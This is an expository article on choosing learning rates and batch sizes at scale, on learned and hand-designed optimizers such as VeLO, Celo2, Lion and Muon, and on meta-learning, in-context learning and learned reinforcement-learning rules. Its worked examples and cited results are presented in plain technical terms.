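In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) identified four differences between µP and a standard setup whose single learning rate falls as 1/*n*, then tested all 16 combinations to find which differences made µP useful. Nearly all the benefit came from keeping the embedding layer's learning rate constant. When they made only that change to the standard setup, training became stable and learning rates transferred about as well as under µP. Weight decay made the loss easier to predict across widths, but when data grew in step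 with model size, it also made large models more sensitive to errors in the predicted learning rate.

These results suggest that the original derivation describes the first part of training well and the rest poorly. A team that only wants a working learning rate can still use the rule with the right weight decay. The derivation's weakness matters more when the team changes its optimizer, batch size or run length, because the theory no longer explains why the old settings worked.

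### Laws fitted to small runs

The alternative is to skip the theory, find the best settings for many small models, and fit a curve through them. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, did this with 3,700 models. Their result, the Step Law, gives the peak learning rate η and the batch size *B* in tokens:

$$\eta = 1.79\,N^{-0.713}D^{0.307} \qquad B = 0.58\,D^{0.571}$$

*N* is the number of weights, excluding embeddings, and *D* is the number of training tokens. For a billion weights and 100 billion tokens, the formulas give a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch of 1.1 million tokens. To test this prediction, which lay outside the range of the fit, the researchers trained 120 models of that size with different settings. The Step Law's settings gave a loss 0.09% above the best they found, while those from earlier rules gave losses 0.37% to 0.95% above it. By Qiu and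 colleagues' conversion from loss to compute, a loss 0.95% above the best wastes about 19% of the compute, and a loss 0.09% above it wastes only about 2%.

The fit took nearly a million GPU-hours, more than three times as many as SmolLM3's main run. Anyone can now use the formula without repeating the fit, but only if their training recipe is similar enough. The researchers found that its settings gave a loss within 0.5% of the best for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their sub-networks for each token, and within 0.25% for different mixtures of text and code. All these models used AdamW, however, so the formula may not suit Muon. The best peak learning rate also depends on where the schedule ends. It was lower when the rate fell only to a tenth of its peak than when it fell to a very low fixed value.

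Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found a way to fit such a law with less compute. A full grid of ten model sizes, ten amounts of data and ten learning rates would take 1,000 runs. They instead tried seven rates at each of four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion weights. For each size, they fitted a parabola to the losses against the logarithm of the learning rate and took its lowest point as the best rate. They also modeled how loss falls with more data, which let them use runs of about 120 billion tokens in place of runs of 500 billion.

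Zhou and colleagues then trained mixture-of-experts models with 4 and 12 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, using either their fitted law or an extended version of µP. The fitted law did better at both sizes. After a final stage with a falling learning rate, the smaller model scored 43.5% on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and 42.8% on a Chinese counterpart with the fitted law, compared with 42.2% and 40.6% with µP. They also found no real gain from using separate learning rates for different layers, which seems to contradict Kalra and Barkeshli. One reason may be that newer models normalise the values that go into the attention scores. When Zhou and colleagues removed that step, the instability that µP is meant to prevent returned.

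The fitted laws disagree, though, even about whether more data calls for a higher or lower learning rate. The table shows how each rule changes the rate when the model or the dataset becomes ten times larger. It includes an earlier Microsoft rule that Li and colleagues used for comparison.

| Rule | Ten times the weights | Ten times the data | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step Law | × 0.19 | × 2.0 | Grows with the data |
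| Microsoft's rule | × 0.59 | × 0.48 | Not part of the rule |
| Zhou and colleagues' rule | × 0.60 | × 0.45 | Fixed at 4 million tokens |

Batch size explains part of this. In *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory*, Shulgin, von Rütte and colleagues (2026) started from a proven limit on how slowly a family of optimizers, including Muon and a simplified Adam, can make progress. They then worked out which settings optimize that limit. With momentum fixed, the best learning rate is proportional to √(*B*/*D*). At a fixed batch size *B*, it falls as the run length *D* grows, as Zhou and colleagues found. A larger batch allows a higher rate because its gradient is less noisy.

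However, the theory does not fully account for the Step Law. If the batch grows as *D* to the power 0.571, √(*B*/*D*) still falls as *D* to the power −0.21, whereas the Step Law's learning rate rises with *D*. The remaining discrepancy may come from differences in schedule and in the range of models tested. A team that changes the length of its run should therefore pick a law fitted with the same batch-size policy and schedule as its own.

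Run length is also hard to test at realistic scale. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) combines µP with a rule based on the cube root of the number of steps, so that a team can set the learning rate for any model width and run length without more tuning. The runs behind the cube-root rule had 5,000 to 20,000 steps, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training run had at least 350,000.

### What large developers use

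Few developers publish enough detail to show how they choose their settings. Kosson and colleagues list Falcon and Cohere among the teams that have described using variants of µP. The evidence for other developers is indirect. Meta used an internal method called MetaP for Llama 4, configuration files for Grok-2 suggest that xAI used µP, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites the µP paper, which OpenAI staff co-wrote.

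*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from the Russian company Yandex on a model with 80 billion weights, gives the most detailed recent account. Yandex's engineers fitted their own law for Muon's learning rate, using models of about 5 and 10 billion weights trained on 100 to 600 billion tokens. For a batch of 33 million tokens, the law gave a learning rate of 0.00051. A formula published by another developer, Poolside, gave about 0.00032 after a rough adjustment for the difference in schedules.

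The engineers then checked their law with two runs of 2 trillion tokens each. Halving the predicted batch size raised the average test score from 63.98% to 64.44%, which should not have happened if the prediction was right. Ten benchmarks improved, one got worse and 48 showed no significant change. The gain was small, but it pointed to a larger problem. The engineers had fitted the law to the loss on text held back from the training data, and ranking models by that loss agreed only 42% with ranking them by test scores. Agreement was 87% to 94% for loss on selected code, web pages or benchmark data.

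Refitting the law to the better datasets raised the predicted learning rate to 0.00082 ± 0.00021, 60% above the first prediction, although the model and training data had not changed. At the new rate, the engineers also had to add a term to the loss to keep the sub-networks' outputs from growing out of control. The fitted law gave Yandex a good starting point, but people still had to choose what to fit it to, test it and stabilize the result.

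### A run that happens only once

Automated control works best when a program can try something, see the result and try again. Fine-tuning runs are short enough to allow this, but there may be little left to gain. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights on four customer datasets. They mainly used LoRA, which trains small added matrices while leaving the original weights unchanged. The best learning rate was about 0.001 at every size. Using that value everywhere raised the loss by less than 0.01 compared with tuning it separately for each case. It also worked on a 30-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model that wasn't used in the fit. A team that fine-tunes with LoRA can therefore start from this value and use its search compute on something else.

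In pretraining at the largest scale, a better learning rate could save a lot of compute, but the developer makes the run only once. An agent can watch the run and react to trouble, but it cannot learn how the same run would have ended with different settings. Population-based training would provide that comparison, but only by training several copies of the model, which would multiply the project's largest expense. This is a strong reason to choose the main hyperparameters beforehand, whether an agent or a human engineer manages the run.

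Small models can still help diagnose failures in the large one. Yang and colleagues ran their method in reverse. They took settings that had made a network of width 8,192 diverge, transferred them to one of width 256, and reproduced the failure. In the small network they found that the attention scores were blowing up, which turned out to be the cause in the large one too. Yandex's engineers likewise reproduced their instability in a model with fewer layers, where they could test fixes with less compute.

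The formulas that people use instead of automated control also come from a search. To fit a law like Zhou and colleagues', someone launches a few dozen small runs, finds the lowest point of each curve, fits a power law through those points and checks the prediction on a larger model. A research agent can write and run the code for all of this, and the runs are small enough that a failed one wastes little compute. Using a formula therefore doesn't rule out automation, since an agent could produce the formula and the large run could then follow it without automated control.

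People designed the experiments behind the laws above, so those experiments don't show how well agents would do this work. Agents would probably find it easier to run the trials than to notice that a fitted law was wrong. An agent that fitted Yandex's first law would have had a smooth curve, a precise prediction and no sign of trouble in the loss it was told to minimise. To find the error, it would have had to train two test runs on 2 trillion tokens each, about 11% of the model's general pretraining data per run, and then accept a difference of half a percentage point as evidence against its own fit.

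## Choosing the rule that updates the weights

A scaling rule sets the numbers in an update rule such as AdamW but keeps the formula people wrote. A learned optimizer replaces the formula with a small neural network, which researchers fit by using it in many training runs. So far, the best learned optimizers match or slightly beat Muon on small language models but do worse than Muon on the largest model tested.

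### A network in place of the formula

Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, wrote the update as

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + g_t(\nabla f(\theta_t), \phi)$$

Here θₜ stands for the weights of the network being trained after *t* steps, and ∇*f* is the gradient of its loss. The optimizer *g* is a second network with its own weights φ. Plain gradient descent is the special case in which *g* multiplies the gradient by minus the learning rate.

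The researchers ran a tiny network separately for each weight, because a single network that took in every gradient would be far too large. The tiny network was an LSTM, which carries a memory from one step to the next, with two layers of 20 units. All the copies share the same φ, but each has its own memory, so the optimizer can build up something like momentum for each weight. Most later designs instead give the network running averages of the gradient and squared gradient, similar to those Adam uses.

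The outer loop fits φ by minimising the losses over whole runs:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \text{average over tasks of } \big[w_1 f(\theta_1) + w_2 f(\theta_2) + \dots + w_T f(\theta_T)\big]$$

Here *T* is the number of steps, and each *w* sets how much its step counts. Andrychowicz and colleagues set every *w* to 1. Counting only the final loss would be closer to what users want, but it would give the outer loop just one piece of feedback per run. Meta-training then repeats four steps:

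1. Draw a task and random starting weights.
2. Train on the task with the current φ and record the losses.
3. Estimate how a small change in φ would have changed their total. This is the meta-gradient.
4. Move φ against the meta-gradient.

The researchers used Adam for the last step. Their learned optimizer then trained a small digit classifier faster than Adam and three other hand-designed rules, each with a tuned learning rate. They had meta-trained it on runs of 100 steps, and it still outperformed the other rules in runs of 200. It also worked on a classifier with twice as many units or a second hidden layer. However, it failed when they changed the activation function, the simple function that each unit applies to its total input. *Learning Gradient Descent* (2017) reported that the loss rose sharply in much longer runs. A replacement for Adam must work on new networks and in long runs,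 and most later research has tried to solve these two problems.

### Why meta-training is hard

Backpropagation, the usual way to compute a gradient, works backwards through a calculation one step at a time. For a meta-gradient, the calculation is an entire training run, and the program has to keep every step in memory. Truncated unrolling reduces the memory needed by working back through only a short segment. Andrychowicz and colleagues used segments of 20 steps, so the meta-gradient left out any effect an update had on losses more than 20 steps later. This causes short-horizon bias, in which the outer loop favors updates that lower the loss quickly.

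A loss with two weights, ½(*u*² + 0.01*v*²), shows the effect. Both weights start at 1, and the best value for both is 0. The curvature (how fast the gradient changes as a weight moves) is 1 for *u* and 0.01 for *v*. With learning rate η, each step multiplies *u* by 1 − η and *v* by 1 − 0.01η. If the outer loop scores the loss after one step, the best rate is almost exactly 1. That rate brings *u* almost to 0 in one step, but *v* is still at 0.37 after 100 steps.

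A rate of 1.9 makes *u* overshoot and swing from side to side, so the loss after one step is about 80 times higher than with a rate of 1. But after 100 steps, *u* has settled and *v* is down to 0.15, and the loss is about six times lower than with a rate of 1. An outer loop that compares rates by the loss after one step would never choose 1.9. Population-based training can settle on low learning rates for a similar reason.

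Longer segments reduce this bias but can make the meta-gradient explode. The effect of an early change on the final weights is a product with one factor for every step in between:

$$\frac{\partial \theta_T}{\partial \theta_k} = \prod_{i=k+1}^{T} \frac{\partial \theta_i}{\partial \theta_{i-1}}$$

For the weight *u*, every factor is 1 − η. At a learning rate of 2.1 the factor is −1.1, so the error grows 1.1-fold per step and about 13,800-fold in 100 steps. The loss from *u* alone after 100 steps is ½(1 − η)²⁰⁰. The meta-gradient, which is the slope of this loss with respect to η, has a magnitude of about 0.00000008 at a learning rate of 1.9 and about 17 billion at 2.1. The first value would barely change the learning rate, while the second would push it far out of range, so no single step size for the outer loop works for both.

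Evolution strategies avoid backpropagation through the run. The program adds a small random change ε to φ and trains a model, then subtracts the same change and trains another. The difference between the two losses shows which way to move. With *P* such pairs, and changes of typical size σ, the estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2 P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \epsilon_i\left[\mathcal{L}(\phi+\epsilon_i) - \mathcal{L}(\phi-\epsilon_i)\right]$$

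Suppose φ is a single number and both ε and σ are 0.1. If the loss is 2.0 after adding ε to φ and 2.4 after subtracting it, the estimated slope is 0.1 × (−0.4) / 0.02 = −2, so φ should go up. The method averages over many values near φ, so it estimates the slope of a smoothed version of the loss, where a sudden jump at one exact setting matters less. It also doesn't need a record of intermediate steps. However, it takes many runs, because each pair tests only one random direction.

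In its basic form, the method updates φ only after complete runs. Persistent evolution strategies, which Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein introduced in 2021, update φ after each segment of a run. They keep a running sum of all the random changes to φ since the run began and multiply each new difference in loss by that sum. The updates therefore account for the effects of earlier changes on later losses, which removes the bias from cutting the run into segments.

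### VeLO's 4,000 TPU-months

The largest published attempt at a general-purpose learned optimizer is Google's *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022). The researchers generated training tasks by randomly combining network types, datasets and sizes, and some tasks consisted of training other learned optimizers. Meta-training ran for about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 TPUs, Google's AI chips, and used roughly 4,000 TPU-months. The researchers used evolution strategies on complete runs and scored only the final loss, which led to lower final losses than scoring the average loss.

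VeLO uses two levels of networks to limit the extra computation per step. For each weight matrix, a tiny network with two hidden layers of four units computes the change to each weight. A much larger LSTM runs once per matrix and sets the parameters of that tiny network. The LSTM's inputs include the training loss and the fraction of the run completed, so the user has to supply the planned number of steps but no learning rate. From these inputs, VeLO learned to increase its step size at the start of training and shrink it towards the end, without a programmed schedule.

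The researchers tested VeLO on 83 small tasks, each designed to take under an hour on one chip. It was faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all of them, more than four times as fast on about half, and more than 16 times as fast on 14%. On over 85% of the tasks, a single VeLO run also beat the best of 1,000 settings for NAdamW, a variant of AdamW.

These tasks resembled the ones used for meta-training, and the advantage faded on less similar ones. VeLO performed worse than hand-designed rules on models with more than about 500 million weights and on runs near or above 200,000 steps. On a language model with 8 billion weights, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned rule that used a quarter of the batch size. In one reinforcement learning test, a simulated four-legged robot trained with VeLO learned only to stand still.

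These limits make it hard for VeLO to save as much compute as the 4,000 TPU-months used to train it. A fourfold speed-up on a one-hour task saves 45 minutes, so it would take about 3.9 million such runs on comparable chips. If VeLO also replaces the 15 trials used to tune Adam's learning rate, about 200,000 tasks would be enough. Large runs could make up the compute much sooner, but VeLO did worst on those.

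In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) independently compared VeLO with five hand-designed rules at default settings. They used four workloads that later appeared in AlgoPerf: advertisement clicks, MRI scans, images and molecules. Adam reached the target for training loss or accuracy in time on all four workloads, while VeLO reached it on only one. On validation data, which the models had not trained on, VeLO reached the target on three workloads, and no hand-designed rule reached it on more than two.

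Rezk and colleagues suggest that the good validation results were partly a side effect of slow training. Stopping early helps on several of the workloads, because models that fit the training data too closely do worse on new data. A team with such a task might still value the result. Language-model pretraining usually uses most text only once, so stopping early helps less and training speed matters more.

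They also dispute that VeLO has no hyperparameters. When they set the step count to 75% of the steps that fitted in the time limit, VeLO reached the training target on advertisement clicks but missed it on molecules. When they used the full number, it reached the target on molecules but missed it on advertisement clicks. A team would therefore have to tune the step count, which reduces the saving.

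### Lion and Muon, two rules with short formulas

An outer loop can also search for a formula instead of fitting a network. Xiangning Chen and colleagues published Lion, the best-known result of this approach, in 2023. Their program started from code for AdamW, made random edits and kept the versions that trained small models well. The researchers then simplified the winner by hand. For a weight *w* with gradient *g*, the rule is

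$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\left[\mathrm{sign}\big(\beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t\big) + \lambda w_{t-1}\right]$$

$$m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t$$

Here *m* is a running average of the gradients, λ is the weight decay, and the usual values of β₁ and β₂ are 0.9 and 0.99. If *m* is 0.5 and the new gradient is −1, the sum inside the brackets is 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35. Its sign is positive, so the weight goes down by the learning rate, apart from weight decay. A sum of 0.001 or 1,000 would give the same step. Lion stores one running average per weight, while Adam stores two.

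Lion needs a lower learning rate than AdamW because each of its steps is the full size of the learning rate, while AdamW's are typically only about 0.2 times that size. Cutting the rate to a fifth would also weaken the decay, which depends on η × λ, so λ has to rise about fivefold to compensate. That roughly fits the values Wen and colleagues found best, 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. Lion's short formula makes this kind of reasoning possible, whereas an optimizer that is a network of learned weights has to be studied by experiment.

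People designed Muon by hand. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced it in 2024 and demonstrated it in public speed contests for training small models. For a weight matrix *W* with *m* rows, *n* columns and gradient *G*, a common version of the rule is

$$M_t = \mu M_{t-1} + G_t$$

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\left[0.2\sqrt{\max(m,n)}\;\mathrm{orth}(M_t) + \lambda W_{t-1}\right]$$

The first line is ordinary momentum, with μ setting how much of the past gradients to keep. Any matrix can be split into independent directions, each with a strength called its singular value. The function "orth" sets all of these strengths to about 1, which makes the update about equally strong in every direction.

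A 2 × 2 example shows how this differs from Adam. Suppose the first gradient is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its singular values are 1.9 and 0.1. Adam's first step depends almost entirely on the signs of the entries, so all four weights move by the same amount. That update has singular values of 2 and 0, which means that the weak direction has disappeared. Muon's update is proportional to

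$$\mathrm{orth}(G) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

in which both singular values are 1. The weak direction now gets as much of the update as the strong one. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, likewise credit this step with amplifying rare directions.

Muon computes orth by Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. In its simplest form, each round replaces every singular value *s* with 1.5*s* − 0.5*s*³. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Muon uses a longer polynomial that converges faster.

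*Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) gives the scaling factor as 0.2√max(*m*, *n*), which makes Muon's steps about as large as Adam's. A typical entry of the orthogonalized update has size 1/√max(*m*, *n*), so the factor brings it to 0.2. Teams can then use one learning rate for the whole network, with AdamW updating the embeddings and non-matrix parameters.

In fair comparisons, AdamW usually needs 1.1 to 1.4 times as much compute as Muon, less than the roughly twofold difference that Muon's advocates have reported. Even this smaller gain is larger than anyone has shown for a learned optimizer on a model with more than a billion weights.

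### Learned optimizers built on small budgets

After VeLO, Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues at the Montreal institute Mila tried to get similar results with far less compute. In *Celo* (2025), they meta-trained an optimizer in 24 GPU-hours. They divided the optimizer into a rule that computes the update and a scheduler that scales every update by the same number. They fitted the rule first, froze it, and then fitted the scheduler.

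They also turned a few tasks into many by changing the scale of the stored weights. If a network multiplies each stored weight by 10 before using it, and the stored values start a tenth as large, its initial outputs don't change. But each update to the stored weights then has ten times the effect, so the optimizer faces a different problem. Celo outperformed VeLO and 15 hand-designed optimizers on a varied set of new tasks. The designers of its successor say Celo failed on large models because its learned schedule did not carry over.

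Celo2, the successor, leaves the learning rate and schedule to the user. It also rescales each update to a standard size, which lowered the loss on a small language model from 3.96 to 3.81. Its meta-training took 4.5 GPU-hours, whereas Moudgil and colleagues estimate that VeLO's took about ten times the compute of GPT-3. Celo2 was meta-trained on only four tasks, all classifying 8 × 8 pixel images, in runs of at most 2,000 steps. It then trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights without instability and reached a lower loss than AdamW or VeLO.

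Part of that success comes from Muon, because Celo2 applies the same orth function to its updates. The learned network added almost nothing to this hand-designed step when Moudgil and colleagues trained a model with 124 million weights. They compared Muon with a version of Celo2 that differed only in the input to orth, which was the learned network's output instead of momentum. Celo2 finished with a loss of 3.35588 and Muon with 3.35636. By Qiu and colleagues' conversion, that difference equals about 0.3% of the compute. Celo2 also stores at least four running averages per weight, compared with Muon's one.

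Long runs remained a weakness. Celo2's meta-training runs varied from 100 to 2,000 steps, with lengths drawn on a logarithmic scale, so every run covered the first 100 steps but only about 23% went beyond 1,000. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien et al., 2026) argues that this wastes compute on early steps that the optimizer already handles well. Its method, ELO, saves each run's lowest-loss state and starts most later runs from a saved state.

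On its own, this change made meta-training unstable, because an untrained optimizer's errors build up over a long run. ELO therefore starts by training the learned optimizer to imitate a hand-designed rule. It mixes the updates from both and rewards the learned optimizer for matching the rule's direction and step size. It gradually shifts the reward to the loss, so that the learned optimizer can improve on the rule it copied. Muon was the best rule for Celo2 to imitate, and meta-training took less than seven GPU-hours.

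Celo2 trained in this way reached a lower loss than both AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights. At 1.3 billion weights, Muon had the lowest loss. On an image classifier, this version of Celo2 scored 76.4% and AdamW 74.0%. However, Celo2 needed stronger random distortion of the training images to avoid overfitting, so a team could not simply swap it into an existing training recipe.

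The wins on small language models are also weaker evidence than they appear. Huang and colleagues used the 124-million-weight model to choose how often runs should start from a saved state, although they did most of this tuning on a simpler optimizer. Moudgil and colleagues had used a 30-million-weight language model to choose details of Celo2's design. Language modelling is not a held-out task if the designers have already used it to make decisions, even if the optimizer was meta-trained on images. Muon won the cleaner test at 1.3 billion weights.

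Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers carry over to larger models less well than good hand-designed rules do. They suggest combining ELO with µP, which adjusts updates to a network's width. Thérien and others had already applied µP to learned optimizers in 2024, calling the result μLO. The combination makes sense because an optimizer trained only on narrow networks has had no chance to learn that wide ones need smaller steps. However, it means that people have to derive how updates should change with scale, since meta-training on tiny tasks can't teach this.

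Better software has removed one practical obstacle to using learned optimizers, their computational overhead. *PyLO* (2025) describes a library whose custom kernels cut this overhead by 86% to 88% compared with a simple implementation. With it, a single GPU can train a model with a billion weights. A team can now try a learned optimizer with little effort, and the decision to use one depends more on its results than on its overhead.

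### Which rules developers have adopted

Dereich, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Adam symmetry theorem*, surveyed the optimizers behind the 28 language models that scored highest on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Every disclosed pretraining optimizer was a version of Adam, AdamW or Muon. No developer reported using Lion or a learned optimizer, but several did not disclose their optimizer, so some may use a learned one privately.

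Muon's spread shows that developers will change their update rule when they expect a large enough gain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 among the models trained with Muon. O'Neill and colleagues note that the Kimi K2 models were also trained with it.

Adam remains popular even though it can miss the best answer on a bowl-shaped loss. Dereich and colleagues studied the problem of finding the number with the smallest average squared distance to random data that takes one of two values. They proved that Adam converges to the right answer only if the two values are equally likely or identical. If the data is 0 nine times out of ten and 10 otherwise, the answer is 1, but Adam ends up somewhere else, even as the learning rate falls towards zero. Plain gradient descent does not have this problem. Adam's error shrinks as batches grow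 and is often too small to matter in practice. Developers trust Adam because, unlike learned optimizers, it has a record of working in many large runs.

Switching optimizers is also harder once a model has been trained with a different one. Most open models were pretrained with Adam. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) found that fine-tuning such models with Muon gave worse results than with Adam, and that stronger updates did more damage. LoRA, which limits how far the model can change, reduced the gap. A new learned optimizer may face the same problem, as VeLO did. When Metz and colleagues used VeLO to continue training a model that another optimizer had partly trained, the loss jumped immediately.

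## Training a model to learn: meta-learning and discovered reinforcement learning rules

The term "meta-learning" covers learned optimizers and three other outer loops: finding starting weights that adapt quickly to new tasks, training a network that can learn while its weights stay fixed, and fitting the rule agents use to learn from reward. Learning with fixed weights is the most widespread, because large language models acquire this ability through ordinary pretraining.

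### Starting weights that adapt quickly

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, kept plain gradient descent and learned only where it starts. In their method, MAML, the inner loop adapts shared starting weights θ to task *i* using a few examples:

$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$$

The outer loop then changes the starting weights to lower the loss after adaptation, measured on fresh examples from the same tasks:

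$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i')$$

Suppose a model has one weight, *w*, and there are two tasks. Task A has the loss ½*w*², which is lowest at 0, and task B has the loss 4.5(*w* − 10)², which is lowest at 10. Ordinary pretraining on both tasks settles at 9, because errors on B increase the loss more. With an inner learning rate of 0.1, one step closes 90% of the gap on B but only 10% of the gap on A. MAML therefore starts at 1, near the minimum for A. Before adaptation, the combined loss is 365 at MAML's starting point and 45 at the pretrained one. After one step on each task, these losses fall to about 4 and 33.

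Finn and colleagues tested MAML on images from five classes that were not in the network's training data. Given one labelled image of each class, the network classified 48.7% of new images correctly. Fine-tuning an ordinary pretrained network gave 28.9%, and guessing would give 20%.

The outer gradient passes through the inner step, so computing it requires second derivatives. Leaving them out made the computation about a third faster and barely changed the accuracy (48.1%). In the two-task example, this shortcut would move the starting point from 1 to 5. Finn and colleagues suggest that it did little harm in their tests because their networks were almost linear over short distances.

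Later experiments cast doubt on how much MAML learns about learning. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019) reports that nearly all the layers stay almost the same during adaptation. ANIL, a variant that adapts only the last layer, did about as well as MAML. Most of MAML's benefit therefore came from features already useful for the new tasks. Schmidhuber (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, complains that people confuse meta-learning with this kind of transfer between datasets. Feature reuse has limits, though. *Meta-ticket* (2022) notes that BOIL, which freezes the last layer and adapts the others, beats both MAML and ANIL when the new tasks come from a different dataset.

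### Learning with frozen weights

A network with memory can learn without updating its weights. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (*Learning to reinforcement learn*, 2016) and Duan, Schulman and colleagues (*RL²*, 2016) independently trained recurrent networks to do this. One of their test problems was a row of slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. A player has to try several machines to find a good one, but every pull of a bad machine wastes a turn.

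After each pull, the network receives its last action and the resulting reward. The program wipes the network's memory only between problems. Over thousands of problems, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusts the weights to increase the total reward. Since the best machine differs from problem to problem, the network can do well only by using its memory to work out which one gives the most reward. After the researchers freeze the weights, the network still improves during each new problem.

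Wang and colleagues trained their network on 20,000 problems, each with two slot machines and 100 pulls. On new problems it beat UCB and Thompson sampling, two standard strategies, but did worse than the Gittins index, which is optimal for this kind of problem. When they removed the reward from the network's inputs, it did no better than chance.

Duan and colleagues tried more machines and longer problems. The table shows the average total reward with 50 machines.

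| Pulls | RL² | Gittins index | UCB1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 84.9 | 85.2 | 84.3 |
| 500 | 438.9 | 463.7 | 457.6 |

The learned strategy fell behind when there were many pulls. To find out why, the researchers trained the same network to copy the Gittins strategy, and it matched that strategy. So the network could represent a better strategy, but the outer loop had failed to find it. Learned optimizers have a similar weakness on long runs.

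Training a network this way also builds in assumptions about which tasks are likely. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes a formal link with Bayesian inference, in which meta-training supplies these assumptions as the prior. Wang and colleagues, for example, used two slot machines whose chances of paying out always added up to 1, so each pull gave information about both. Standard strategies ignore this link between the machines, but a network trained on such pairs can learn to use it. The same assumption would mislead the network if the machines were unrelated.

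### In-context learning in language models

A large language model given "1 → 2, 2 → 4, 3 →" will probably continue with 6, even though none of its weights change. This is called in-context learning, and OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 described it as the inner loop of a meta-learning process whose outer loop is pretraining.

The training text supplies the tasks for this outer loop, in place of the slot-machine problems. These tasks are far more varied, and nobody had to design them. Documents are full of local patterns: a table keeps to one format, a story to the same characters, and a glossary to one pair of languages. A model that works out the pattern from the first half of a document can predict the second half better, so next-token training favours weights that do this.

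Attention can carry out a step of gradient descent. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed this in 2022 for a simplified form of attention. Take the model *y* = *wx* with *w* starting at 0, and a squared-error loss of ½(*wx* − *y*)² summed over the examples in the prompt. One gradient step sets *w* to the learning rate η times the sum of every *xᵢyᵢ*. The prediction for a new input *x* is then

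$$\hat y = \eta \sum_i y_i \,(x_i x)$$

Simplified attention can compute the same sum. It multiplies the new input by each earlier input to get a weight, multiplies each earlier output by its weight, and adds the results. For the prompt above, the sum is 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30. Multiplying this by a learning rate of 0.1 gives a prediction of 3, and a rate of 0.2 gives exactly 6. When von Oswald and colleagues trained such layers on regression problems, the layers' predictions closely matched those of gradient descent. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues, also in 2022, trained more standard Transformers on linear regression. The predictions resembled those of gradient descent or of exact regression formulas, depending on the network's depth and the noise in the data.

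Other results count against taking this idea literally. Deqing Fu and colleagues found in 2023 that Transformers trained on linear regression approach the answer much faster from layer to layer than gradient descent would. Their rate of improvement was closer to that of Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the loss. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues studied LLaMA-7B, a language model trained on ordinary text, and compared giving it examples in a prompt with fine-tuning it on the same examples. The order of the examples mattered more in the prompt, and the two methods changed the model's outputs in different ways.

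Sometimes a model learns little from the examples in its prompt. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones, and the accuracy of 12 language models on classification and multiple-choice questions barely fell. Random labels can't teach a task, so the prompt must mainly have helped the models identify one they already knew. But in 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues reported that when a prompt consistently swapped the labels, large models tended to follow the swap, while small ones mostly ignored it.

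Large language models therefore do learn new input–output rules from a prompt. Attention can implement gradient descent, but the best evidence that it does so comes from small networks trained only on regression. (Whether a model's inner learning process could have goals of its own, a possibility known as mesa-optimization, is a separate question.)

### Learning the reinforcement learning rule

MAML, RL² and next-token training all use a hand-written rule to change the weights. Reinforcement learning looks like a promising place to replace that rule with a learned one. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that its algorithms are often adapted from other kinds of learning and do not suit it well.

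A typical hand-written rule gives the agent a target. In DQN, an early rule for video games, the agent estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. The target for that estimate is the reward just received plus a slightly reduced estimate for the next situation. If the reward is 1, the next estimate is 5 and the reduction factor is 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, so an agent whose current estimate is 4 raises it.

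*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, *Nature*, 2025) describes DiscoRL, a method in which a neural network, the meta-network, produces the agent's training targets. The meta-network takes in the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and its outputs include target probabilities for the agent's actions. If the agent chooses "left" half the time and the target is 70%, gradient descent adjusts the agent's weights to make "left" more likely.

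The meta-network also produces targets for an extra set of predictions. The designers left the meaning of these predictions unspecified to allow for quantities that no one had thought of predicting. After training, the predictions carried information about large upcoming rewards and how uncertain the agent's future choices would be.

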